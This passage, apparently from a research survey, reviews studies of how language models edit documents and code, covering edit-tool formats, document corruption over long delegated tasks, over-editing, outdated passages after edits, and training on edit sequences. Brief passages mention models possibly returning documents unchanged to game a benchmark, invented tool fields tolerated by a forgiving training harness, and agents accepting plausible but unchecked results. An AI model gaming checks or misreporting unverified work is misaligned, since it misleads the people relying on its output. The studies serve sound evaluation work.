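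Most of that improvement came from the training and little from the freedom to choose, since an editor trained the same way but restricted to string replacement reached 80.2%. Letting the editor choose did lower the cost of a test run, from $244.70 to $215.90. A separate editor also has to edit well. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as editor, GPT-5 solved 68.5% of the tasks, fewer than when it wrote its own edits.

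### Newer models and unfamiliar tools

Better models might be expected to make these remedies unnecessary, but the programmer Armin Ronacher noticed a change in the other direction. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes misuse the edit tool of Pi, the agent that accepts several replacements in one call. Older Claude models don't have this problem. Each replacement in Pi should have two fields, the old text and the new, but the newer models sometimes add another:

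```
{"oldText": "import csv",
 "newText": "import csv\nfrom datetime import date",
 "requireUnique": true}
```

Pi has no field called `requireUnique`, so it rejects calls that include it. The models also made up `matchCase`, `in_file`, `oldText2` and many other fields. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the last byte.

A simple request to edit a file didn't produce the fault, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context halved the failure rate. Turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing any field that the tool doesn't define, eliminated the failures.

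Ronacher suspects that the cause is training in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old text and one new text, plus an optional field for replacing every occurrence. Its harness accepts alternative names for fields and silently drops unrecognised ones. If a model trains with such a harness, a call with an invented field still works and can earn a reward, so training does little to discourage invented fields. The model may also learn to add an optional field after the new text. Pi's format has no such field, so the model makes up a name for one.

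This explanation fits the details well, especially the extra fields' position after the new text and the different name they have almost every time. But it is a conjecture, since Anthropic hasn't published the training setup and Ronacher could reproduce the fault only with one user's transcripts. The OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tried didn't show the fault, although OpenAI also trains its models on a particular edit format, so such training alone doesn't seem to cause it. Ronacher puts much of the blame on the forgiving harness, which would explain the difference if OpenAI's training harness is stricter.

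A developer could turn on strict mode, but Anthropic limits how complex a tool's definition can be in that mode. In a comment on *Better Models*, Willison (2026) asks whether an agent like Pi should instead include several edit tools and give each model the one it uses best, as OpenCode already does for GPT models.

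## Does editing in place protect the text that should stay the same?

A successful edit should have a clear advantage over a rewrite, because a model can't miscopy text that it never writes again. Suppose a model gets one token in 100,000 wrong when it copies. If it makes 20 small changes to a 4,000-token document and rewrites the document each time, it copies about 80,000 tokens. The chance of at least one mistake is

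$$1-(1-0.00001)^{80{,}000}\approx 0.55.$$

When the model makes 20 one-line string replacements, the harness leaves nearly all of the text alone. If the model miscopies the old text, the edit usually fails and the file stays as it was. The model can still alter words that should stay the same when it repeats them in the new text, but there are few of these.

Editing in place can also protect other people's changes. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that reads a shared file, works on it and writes the whole file back. If a co-author has revised another section in the meantime, the agent overwrites that revision, even though the new file compiles and includes the requested change. A string replacement elsewhere in the file would have left the co-author's section alone. But a patch can also delete a citation or change an unrelated file, so RevGuard checks each edit against a contract, set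 beforehand, that specifies what the edit may change and which version of the document it applies to.

*PatchWrite* (2026) limits each edit to a few lines of a research manuscript and keeps the edit only if the manuscript still compiles. In a stress test with eight faults in each of 24 short manuscripts, this method scored 1.00 for preserving the rest of the text, while the alternative scored 0.00. The test used prepared edits, so the result follows largely from the tool's design. Measuring how much damage models do when they choose the edits themselves requires a different kind of test.

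### Twenty tasks in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured that damage over long series of tasks. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming. It has 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten editing tasks.

Every task comes with a second task that reverses it. One document, for example, is the ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split it into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in order of date. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so nobody has to write a model answer for the files in between. Laban and colleagues chained ten such round trips, which makes 20 interactions. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version after $k$ interactions,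 the reconstruction score is

$$\mathrm{RS@}k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, which the study reports as a percentage.

Each field has its own measure. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't.

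A model could cheat by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 steps, and it found that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools. Each interaction was a new session in which the model received the documents, along with some related but irrelevant files, and wrote out the changed files in full. The original documents had between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. These are the scores of six of the 19 models, with the share of runs in which the score fell by at least ten points in a single round trip:

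| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after one round trip but were almost 16 points apart after ten.

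Python was the main exception. In that field, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT 5.2 tended to do slightly worse on documents that read like ordinary prose and slightly better on repetitive ones.

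Scattered copying mistakes, like those in the calculation above, can't explain most of this loss. They would lower the score a little at every step, but the models often returned a document almost intact and then lost ten to thirty points or more in one round trip. For GPT 5.4, these large drops made up 81% of the total loss. GPT 5.4 also damaged a larger share of longer documents, which wouldn't happen if every token had the same small risk of being miscopied. In a smaller experiment in five fields, its final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% for documents of about 10,000.

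GPT 5.4 also kept more of the content when it repeated a single task for all ten round trips (87.1%) than when the tasks varied (66.9%). Splitting, merging and classifying did more harm than local changes to the wording. Many of the large failures therefore probably came from the reorganisation itself, for example when a model put an entry in the wrong file and then failed to bring it back.

To separate missing content from altered content, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries. If the original has $n$ elements, the final version has $m$ and the score is $\mathrm{RS}$, then

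$$\text{deletion} = 1-\min\left(\frac{m}{n},1\right), \qquad \text{corruption} = \min\left(\frac{m}{n},1\right)-\mathrm{RS}.$$

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 entries and a score of 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.20. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models' mistakes are harder to find because most of their loss comes from altered entries, which can leave a document looking complete, while missing entries make it shorter.

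### The dispute over tools

Laban and colleagues then gave four models tools, expecting that targeted changes might do less damage. All four did worse:

| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Edits made by code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 10% |

The tools should even have helped the models by letting them skip irrelevant files. Without tools, every file was in the model's context, and removing the irrelevant ones raised GPT 5.4's score from 71.5% to 77.8%. With tools, the model was given only the file names and chose which files to open, and GPT 5.4 read just 16% of the irrelevant ones. Laban and colleagues suggest that tool use lengthened the context, since the models read two to five times as many tokens. They also point out that the benchmark has no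 tasks that a short program could easily complete.

Simon Willison doubted the result in a Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that a harness that reads and writes whole files is "just round-tripping with an extra step", and that commands to replace and insert text are essential for avoiding such rewrites. The paper's appendix confirms that the harness lacked these commands. Its five tools let the model read, write or delete a file, run a Python script, and finish. Laban and colleagues had themselves described the harness as basic.

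But the models could edit a file without rewriting it. Willison acknowledged that a Python script can replace one string with another in a single line. He also found the harness's code and quoted its prompt, which told the model to use whichever method was most effective, running programs or writing files directly. GPT 5.4 wrote the files directly for 49% of its edits and GPT 5.1 for 81%. For those edits, the experiment mostly compared two ways of rewriting. The two models that used code most also lost the least from having tools, which fits Willison's argument, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

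String replacement might not have helped much with these tasks. To sort a ledger into separate files, a model has to move every entry, and string replacement can't move text unless the model writes it out again. A Hacker News commenter described the same problem in Claude Code, which has a string-replacement tool. Code comments disappeared when it moved part of a function to another file, and the commenter wanted agents to be able to cut and paste. Another commenter, who develops coding agents, doubted that string replacement is any more accurate than a full rewrite with current models. Neither commenter gave measurements.

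The researchers replied in May 2026, in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They agreed that readers should not treat their simplified harness as representative of production systems, which can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. They described the benchmark as a stress test and stood by their main finding, a loss of about 19% to 34% for strong models and less than 1% in Python. The reply gives no figures for how much a production system would reduce the loss.

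The experiment shows that models can badly damage documents when they rewrite them, even when they can run code. It didn't test how well string replacement protects a document, because no model had a tool for it, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with one. The scores will also be out of date for the best current models, since GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026 and progress has been fast. The version of GPT 4o in the study, which was 16 months older, scored 14.7% on the same test. A useful rerun would include small local corrections as well as reorganisations, because editing in place should help most with small corrections.

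### Changing more than the task requires

An edit tool reduces how much text a model has to rewrite, but the model still chooses how much to change. It can quote an entire function as the old text and replace it with a different one, and the harness will report success. Changing more than a task requires is called over-editing.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing on 400 short Python functions. They started with correct code and planted one or two small bugs in each function, such as a wrong comparison or list index, so they knew the smallest repair was to undo those bugs. That repair changed a single token in half of the functions and never changed more than two lines.

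Let $C$ be the function with the bug, $G$ the correct original and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d(X,Y)$ is the smallest number of tokens that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn $X$ into $Y$, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The excess distance is

$$E(M) = d(M,C)-d(G,C).$$

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one wrong comparison. The smallest repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model fixes the comparison and also adds 25 tokens of input checks, its repair has a distance of 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess is 0.198.

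That is close to the study's average of 0.195, which includes only repairs that passed the tests. Some repairs were far larger. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks for invalid input and missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 successful repairs with very high excess from five leading models. About 64% added general checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the problem again in a different way, and 35% changed what the function returned or its side effects.

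Some extra checks might be improvements, and a bug can have more than one reasonable fix. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 large repairs and judged the extra changes unnecessary in 82% of the cases they could decide. Three experienced programmers also compared pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. In about 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, they found the repair with lower excess easier to review.

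When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. The excess for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed because its repairs were already small. The models could evidently make smaller repairs, but many of them, when asked to fix a function, tried to improve it as well.

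The comparison used the finished functions, so it doesn't show whether an edit tool would have limited the models' changes. But many of the additions were deliberate new code, and a model can also insert unnecessary code with an edit tool.

Agents make a similar mistake with documentation. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can identify when a change to a program requires an update to its user guide. Agents sometimes document an internal renaming that no user would notice, typically because the name sounds relevant or an existing page mentions that part of the program. Once an agent decides to make an edit, it tends to look for somewhere to put the text.

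Small edits can cause damage too. In *DocOps* (2026), agents working on office documents made the requested local change but broke formulas, heading levels, bookmarks or other parts of the document's structure. A spreadsheet can look right after such an edit but calculate the wrong totals.

### Training models to make smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the habit of over-editing out of a small model, Qwen3-4B. They compared four methods, using thousands of functions with planted bugs. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the smallest repair. In a second version, it wrote eight repairs of its own for each bug and learned from the three smallest that passed the tests. Preference training taught it to favour the smallest of its successful repairs over the largest. In reinforcement learning, the model tried 16 repairs for each bug and received a reward for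 each. A repair that failed the tests earned −0.2, and a successful one earned

$$r(M)=0.1-E(M).$$

A successful repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than a failed one. After training, Zhu and colleagues tested each model on the kinds of bug it had seen and on 20 other kinds. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a general test of programming, on which the original model had scored 32.6%:

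| Training | Repairs that passed, familiar bugs | Repairs that passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, smallest repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, the model's own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training on the smallest repairs gave the best results on familiar bugs, but the model had mostly learned to undo those particular bugs. It failed on more than half of the new ones and lost much of its general programming ability. On average, it made very few unnecessary changes when repairing new bugs, but that average means little because it leaves out all of those failures. Reinforcement learning produced small repairs on new bugs without the loss of general programming ability.

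When the only reward was for passing the tests, the average excess was 0.189, nearly four times as high as with the reward for small edits. Developers who reward coding agents only for working code may therefore do little to discourage over-editing.

On real bugs in Java programs, the 4-billion-parameter model changed an average of 52 tokens before reinforcement learning and 35 after. It fixed only about 7% of the bugs in either case, so this is modest evidence that the habit of making smaller edits carries over to ordinary work.

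### When rewriting works better

Preserving text is useful only if the text is still right. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) studies summaries that go out of date as news arrives. For example, an early report on battery fires might mention three deaths, while later reports mention eight.

Their method uses a masked diffusion model, which can fill blanks anywhere in a text. A detector scores each word of the old summary by how likely it is to need changing. The software blanks out the words with the highest scores, and the model fills the blanks using the new information. They compared this with two methods that use Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. In one, the model criticised and revised the old summary, and in the other it wrote a new summary from scratch.

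Zou and colleagues used two collections. StreamSum consists of invented news stories in which later events overturn earlier reports, and DialogSum consists of conversations that the first summary covers only up to the halfway point. A program called AlignScore rated from 0 to 1 how well the full source supported each summary. The table also gives the share of the old summary that each method changed, measured by edit distance:

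| Method | StreamSum, support | StreamSum, changed | DialogSum, support | DialogSum, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old summary | 0.543 | 0% | 0.851 | 0% |
| Filling blanks | 0.690 | 31% | 0.879 | 9% |
| Criticising and revising | 0.717 | 27% | 0.865 | 13% |
| Writing a new summary | 0.860 | 87% | 0.826 | 77% |

Writing a new summary was clearly best on the news stories but worst on the conversations, where the new summaries had less support than the old ones they replaced. The figures for filling blanks come from a different model, so the fairest comparison is between the two methods that use Llama-3-8B, and it gives the same result.

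The two collections differ in how much of the old summary had gone out of date. Zou and colleagues selected news stories whose early reports gave little support to the final summary, so most of the old text needed replacing. The conversations usually continued much as they had begun. A night bus report with one wrong figure is like the conversations, and string replacement suits it well. If the city has since closed the service, the report is more like the news stories, and an agent that corrects it one sentence at a time may leave much of the old account in place.

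An agent therefore has to judge how much of a text is out of date before it chooses a method. The editor in SWE-Edit learned to choose between string replacement and a full rewrite for code, but the right amount of editing can differ even between texts of the same kind. Zou and colleagues measured an average support of 0.879 when they filled blanks only in the quarter of the conversation summaries that their detector rated most doubtful. Filling blanks in all of the summaries lowered the average to 0.858, because the model also changed summaries that had been right. For the news stories, repairing every summary raised the score from 0.586 to 0.690.

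## Does the rest of a document keep up when one part changes?

A correct edit can make a passage elsewhere wrong. When a model writes a text in a single pass, it chooses each sentence with the final version of everything above it in context, so the later text follows from the opening even if the opening is poor. If the model then replaces the opening, the later paragraphs still follow from the old one, and some may rest on a claim or number that is no longer there.

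### Three causes become four

Suppose that a model is writing a report on why a town's library has lost visitors. The introduction names three causes: shorter opening hours, a cancelled bus route and a smaller budget for books. Sections 2, 3 and 4 cover them in that order. While drafting, the model finds that higher parking charges also kept people away, so it inserts a section on parking after the one on the bus. Eight other passages now have to change:

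| Passage | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "Three causes explain the fall" | "Four causes explain the fall" |
| Introduction, main claim | "The fall has three causes" | Four causes, including parking |
| Introduction, outline | "Sections 2 to 4 take them in turn" | "Sections 2 to 5" |
| Heading of the section on books | "4. Fewer new books" | "5. Fewer new books" |
| Cross-reference in the section on hours | "See Section 4 on the book budget" | "See Section 5" |
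| Table of causes | Three rows that add up to the whole fall | Four rows, with new shares |
| Section on the bus | "The only cause to do with getting there" | "One of two causes" |
| Conclusion | "Restoring the hours, the bus and the budget would reverse the fall" | Parking charges as well |

A search for the word "three" would find only the first two. Suppose that the model finds and corrects each passage with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is

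$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66,$$

so about one report in three would keep at least one outdated passage. These numbers are only an illustration, and the successes probably aren't independent. A model that rereads the whole file may catch all eight, while one that never looks beyond the new section will miss them all. If the eight corrections always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 0.95. Some passages are also much harder to find than others.

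### Sentences that don't repeat the changed fact

Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, measured how much harder. The test uses artificial research manuscripts in which one fact changes. In one of them, a collection shrinks from 215 documents to 80. Some of the sentences that depend on this fact repeat the number, but others only describe the collection, for instance as "neither tiny nor sprawling". Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the five models:

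| How the sentence depends on the fact | Sentences | Correctly updated |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the number | 1,239 | 100% |
| Uses a standard label, such as "medium-scale" | 226 | 99.6% |
| Uses a common paraphrase, such as "of intermediate scope" | 168 | 72.6% |
| Uses free wording | 274 | 70.1% |

The weakest model updated only 14.8% of the sentences in the two harder groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated most of these updates, and its ratings closely matched an independent human rater's on a small sample.

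The models in this experiment wrote out the whole revised manuscript but repeated most of the outdated sentences word for word, so rewriting a document doesn't solve the problem either. Asking Opus to write a short plan before revising lowered its score on the harder sentences from 70.5% to 55.5%. The plan may have left out some of these sentences, or it may have made the model too cautious about changing anything else, but Kruthof's data can't separate these explanations.

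Such sentences are common in real papers. Kruthof used GPT-5-mini as a classifier and found descriptions that depend on a number in 74 of 199 recent papers on computational linguistics. The library report has two, one about the bus and one in the conclusion. If the model corrects each of these with a probability of 0.7 and each of the other six passages with a probability of 0.99, the chance of a fully consistent report falls to about 0.46.

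### A map of what depends on what

One remedy is to record the dependencies and show the model the relevant ones at each edit. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, divide a document into units, such as sections, paragraphs and figures, and link them in a graph. There are four kinds of link:

- an explicit reference, such as "see Section 4"
- a prerequisite, where one unit makes no sense without another
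- containment, as of a paragraph in a section
- a similar topic

When a user requests an edit, the software collects the target and the units linked to it in either direction. It ranks them by kind of link, in the order above, and gives the model as many as fit in about 1,500 tokens. After the edit, it checks that references still point to something that exists, that terms match, and that related passages haven't diverged. Then it updates the graph.

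Wang and colleagues tested this with six models on 1,900 cases, using generated documents. The main text counts 200 cases of cross-reference updates, such as changing the caption of a figure that several paragraphs describe, while a fuller breakdown in the appendix lists 300. These are the averages over all cases:

| What the model sees | Consistency | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens around the target | 44.2% | 31.5% |
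| Passages on similar topics | 49.8% | 35.2% |
| The whole document | 56.6% | 41.0% |
| Past conversation and similar passages | 58.3% | 43.2% |
| Similar passages and their neighbours in the outline | 63.5% | 52.3% |
| LEDGER's selection | 76.5% | 78.1% |

LEDGER reached 86% consistency on cross-reference updates but only 54% when sections had to move, merge or split. Explicit references contributed most to consistency, which averaged 70.8% without them.

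The comparison with the whole-document condition isn't entirely fair. The model could read everything in that condition but changed only the target section, so it couldn't have repaired an outdated passage elsewhere. The scores are also hard to interpret because LEDGER's pass rate is higher than its consistency score, even though passing a case should require consistency.

The graph could easily miss the hardest passages in the library report. To save time, the software usually looks for prerequisites only among the nearest five to ten units. The conclusion is much further than that from the introduction and doesn't refer to it by number, so the software could link the two only by their similar topic, and it gives such links the lowest priority.

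### Several edits in one document

Even when an agent knows everything that has to change, it still has to make all the changes without spoiling one another. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WordEval*, gave eight agents 546 tasks that need a single edit in Microsoft Word and 96 that combine several. A program then checked the properties of the resulting document, including some that should have stayed the same. The table shows four of the agents and the average of three people:

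| Agent | Single edits passed | Combined edits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.2 | 58.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4% | 31.2% |
| People | 85.2% | 69.4% |

Every agent did worse on combined edits, by between 3 and 19 percentage points. The best agent's drop was much smaller than it would have been if its success on each edit were independent. The combined tasks contain 3.3 edits on average, so at an independent pass rate of 87.5% per edit, it would have completed only about 64% of them. Its successes seem to cluster in the same tasks, although the combined tasks may also use easier commands. For weaker agents, interaction between edits could be a serious problem. GLM-5.2 could do every edit separately in eight of the tasks where one edit affects the layout that another depends on,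 but it completed only two of those eight.

Word can do some of the updating automatically. If the numbers in the library report are list numbers and reference fields rather than typed text, Word can renumber the headings and cross-references after an insertion. Park and colleagues show an agent typing bullet characters instead of creating a list, which looks the same on the page but doesn't update automatically.

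Longer tasks are harder still. *DocOps* has 210 tasks on spreadsheets, Word files, slides and PDFs, and it checks both the requested change and the parts that should stay the same. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's average pass rate across all the harnesses it was tested with, including a very limited one, was 72.5% on single edits but only 23.7% on tasks that span several documents.

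The number of steps doesn't fully explain this decline. Across all the agents, spreadsheets had the highest pass rate of the four file types for single edits, but the lowest for long tasks within one document (5.8%, compared with 23.3% for PDFs). Spreadsheet formulas refer to other cells, so one error can spread through the file, whereas the pages of a PDF depend little on each other. The most common type of failure was insufficient checking, where agents accepted results that looked plausible, such as a spreadsheet with fixed numbers instead of formulas.

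### When someone else changes the file

A passage can also go out of date because a person edits the file while the agent is working. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users made changes in 59% of a collection of real coding sessions. They then tested how nine models handle a change that conflicts with the task. In each of 200 programming tasks, their software waited until the agent reached the relevant code, altered about seven lines, and sent a message saying the user had made the change. The altered lines looked reasonable, but they made even the known correct solution fail.

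These edits lowered the average share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score both without the edits (85.2%) and with them (83.3%). In a control experiment with seven models, helpful edits changed the average by only 0.1 points, so the harm came from the conflict, not the interruption.

Tan and colleagues examined failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with something wrong, and in 11.6% it had resolved only part of the conflict. They conclude that agents often fail to reinspect the changed code and test the behaviour it affects.

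More inspection didn't reliably help, though. In a smaller sample, GPT 5.5 acted against the user's last edit in 90% of runs, while Kimi K2.6 did so in 80% despite reading more than three times as often. Of the runs in which agents acted against the edit, 28% still failed, and the median number of tests was one in both successful and failed runs. An agent has to read the right code and run a test that exercises it.

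Some agents may have noticed the conflict and left the code alone because the user seemed to want it that way. The software could also make the same edit up to three times, which would look to an agent like the user insisting. But deference can't be the whole explanation, since MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points even when the edit came without a message, compared with 12 points when it came with one. The harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, didn't make agents reread the altered file, and agents that did reread it still had to recognise the conflict.

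### What tests catch in code and miss in prose

If the sales script uses `date` without importing it, Python stops with an error that gives the undefined name and the line number. Type checkers can find similar faults before a program runs. *CodeCRDT* (2025) uses one to detect broken references after several agents' edits have merged without text conflicts.

These checks can catch a problem late. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that adapted a scheduling library to Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one. Developers' later code then relied on names that the agent's version had never defined, and eight of ten tests failed. The agent working on the project at that point couldn't miss the failure, but the cause lay two tasks back.

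Text that accompanies code, such as the sales script's header comment, gets no such protection. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a coding agent's instructions contained an old test command. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. The agent had sent the output through a second command, which finished normally, so the shell reported success. The agent still fixed the bug in nearly every run, sometimes after a few extra calls.

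When a project's instruction file and code disagree, coding agents tend to follow the instruction file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a project that has moved from `print` to a logging library while its instruction file still recommends `print`. Adding one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation led two agents to follow the code in nine out of ten choices. An essay has no equivalent rule, because if its introduction and conclusion disagree, either could be out of date.

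A program can check prose for references whose targets don't exist, as LEDGER does, but this wouldn't catch the wrong cross-reference in the library report. "See Section 4 on the book budget" passes the check because there is still a Section 4, although it is now about parking. No ordinary tool would detect that the conclusion omits a cause.

### Rereading the finished text

An agent could reread the whole document after its last edit. This takes little compute for a report of 4,000 tokens, and the agent doesn't need a record of which passages depend on which. How well it works depends on how many inconsistencies the model notices. The closest evidence comes from errors that researchers planted in other people's papers.

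Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, put three errors into each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, an absurd phrase, and a reversed claim, such as "deteriorations" for "improvements". Gemini 3.0 Pro found 21 of the 36 errors in twelve papers given to it singly or in two small batches, including half of the reversed claims. In six further batches of eight papers, it found only 4 of 144 errors and reported others that didn't exist, such as a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues attribute the drop to larger batches, but the model did well on an earlier batch of seven. It had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open some.

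This is a small test of one model, but other studies have found similar problems. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. People also find it difficult to spot inconsistencies, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart in an unfamiliar text, according to psychological research summarised in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026). *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers for a machine-learning conference, many between a figure and the text.

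A reread that catches half of the remaining errors is still worth having. If it introduced no new errors, it would raise the chance of a fully consistent library report from 0.66 to about 0.82 in the first calculation, and from 0.46 to about 0.70 in the second, where two passages are harder to find. But Gemini's list of errors for one paper included six that Parekh and colleagues hadn't planted, and an agent that "corrected" such findings could damage a sound text. String replacement would at least fail if the agent tried to remove a phrase that isn't in the text.

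Checking selected passages side by side may work better than reading from start to finish. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models missed most of the contradictions that human readers had found in full papers, but did much better when the researchers tested them on the problem in isolation. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that searches for likely conflicts. Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used it.

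An agent needs a way to choose which passages to compare. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) updates written instructions for agents by following a list of declared dependencies. If a payment service changes its unit of currency, for example, the software checks the related calls and examples, and keeps the old version of the instructions if any check fails or is inconclusive. But the software can't infer undeclared dependencies, so it would check the library report's conclusion only if someone had recorded that the conclusion depends on the list of causes.

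## Do records of edits teach models a more human order of writing?

Language models learn mostly from finished texts, which don't show how anyone wrote them. Records of edits could supply that information, and developers can get them in three ways. Software can cut a finished text into invented edits, with a sampling rule setting their order. A recorder can save what people do as they write, in the order they do it. Or a harness can save the trajectories of agents, in which case the order comes from another model.

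Training on records of edits might improve a model's results, or it might bring the model's composition order (the order in which it writes and revises the parts of a text) closer to a person's. Either could happen without the other. A model could solve more programming problems by writing in small steps that no programmer would take in that order, while a model that faithfully copied a beginner would also copy the beginner's unnecessary steps. Most studies have measured only the results.

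### Cutting a finished program into edits

Invented edits are the easiest to produce, because they can be generated from any finished program. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) introduced an algorithm for this called LintSeq. It relies on a linter, a tool that checks code for errors, such as undefined names, without running it.

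LintSeq works backwards from the finished program. It deletes a random line and runs the linter on the rest. If the deletion has caused new errors, it deletes the affected lines too, and checks again until there are none. Then it draws another line, and continues until the file is empty. Take this program:

```
1  import csv
2  rows = list(csv.reader(open("orders.csv")))
3  total = sum(float(row[1]) for row in rows)
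4  print(len(rows), "orders")
5  print(total)
```

One possible run goes as follows:

| Line drawn | Lines that go with it | Lines left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, which prints `total` | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | None | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, which uses `csv` | None |

In reverse, this becomes three edits that build the program. The first inserts lines 1 and 2, the second inserts line 4, and the third inserts lines 3 and 5 around it. LintSeq writes each edit as a patch that gives its position by line number.

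If the algorithm had picked line 1 first, it would have removed the whole program at once, because every other line depends on the import directly or indirectly. This happens in one run out of five, and the resulting training example shows a program written from top to bottom in a single edit.

A LintSeq sequence can still add an import late. In the sales script, an edit near the end could add the `date` import at the top together with the code that uses it near line 380. The model would then choose the library just before writing that code, instead of at the start of the script. But the code can never come before the import, because the linter would report an error until the import was added. For the same reason, LintSeq never shows a programmer calling a function before writing it.

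A header comment, by contrast, doesn't depend on anything that a linter checks, so it can come first, last or anywhere in between. It always appears in its final wording, because LintSeq only inserts lines of the finished program and never shows a revision. The order is random, as long as it satisfies the linter, and Piterbarg and colleagues didn't compare it with the order in which people write.

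### What the invented edits improved

Piterbarg and colleagues collected about 88,900 instructions, each with a Python program that carries it out, and generated five edit sequences for each program. The programs averaged 14 lines and the sequences about four edits. They trained two versions of each of six models, which ranged from 150 million to 14 billion parameters. One version was trained on the edit sequences and the other on the whole programs, for the same number of steps. A model trained on edits writes all its edits one after another before separate software applies them, so it never sees the partly edited file.

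These are the results of the four larger models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems:

| Model | First attempt, whole programs | First attempt, edits | Any of 50 attempts, whole programs | Any of 50 attempts, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion | 15.3% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 55.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 35.2% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 87.3% |
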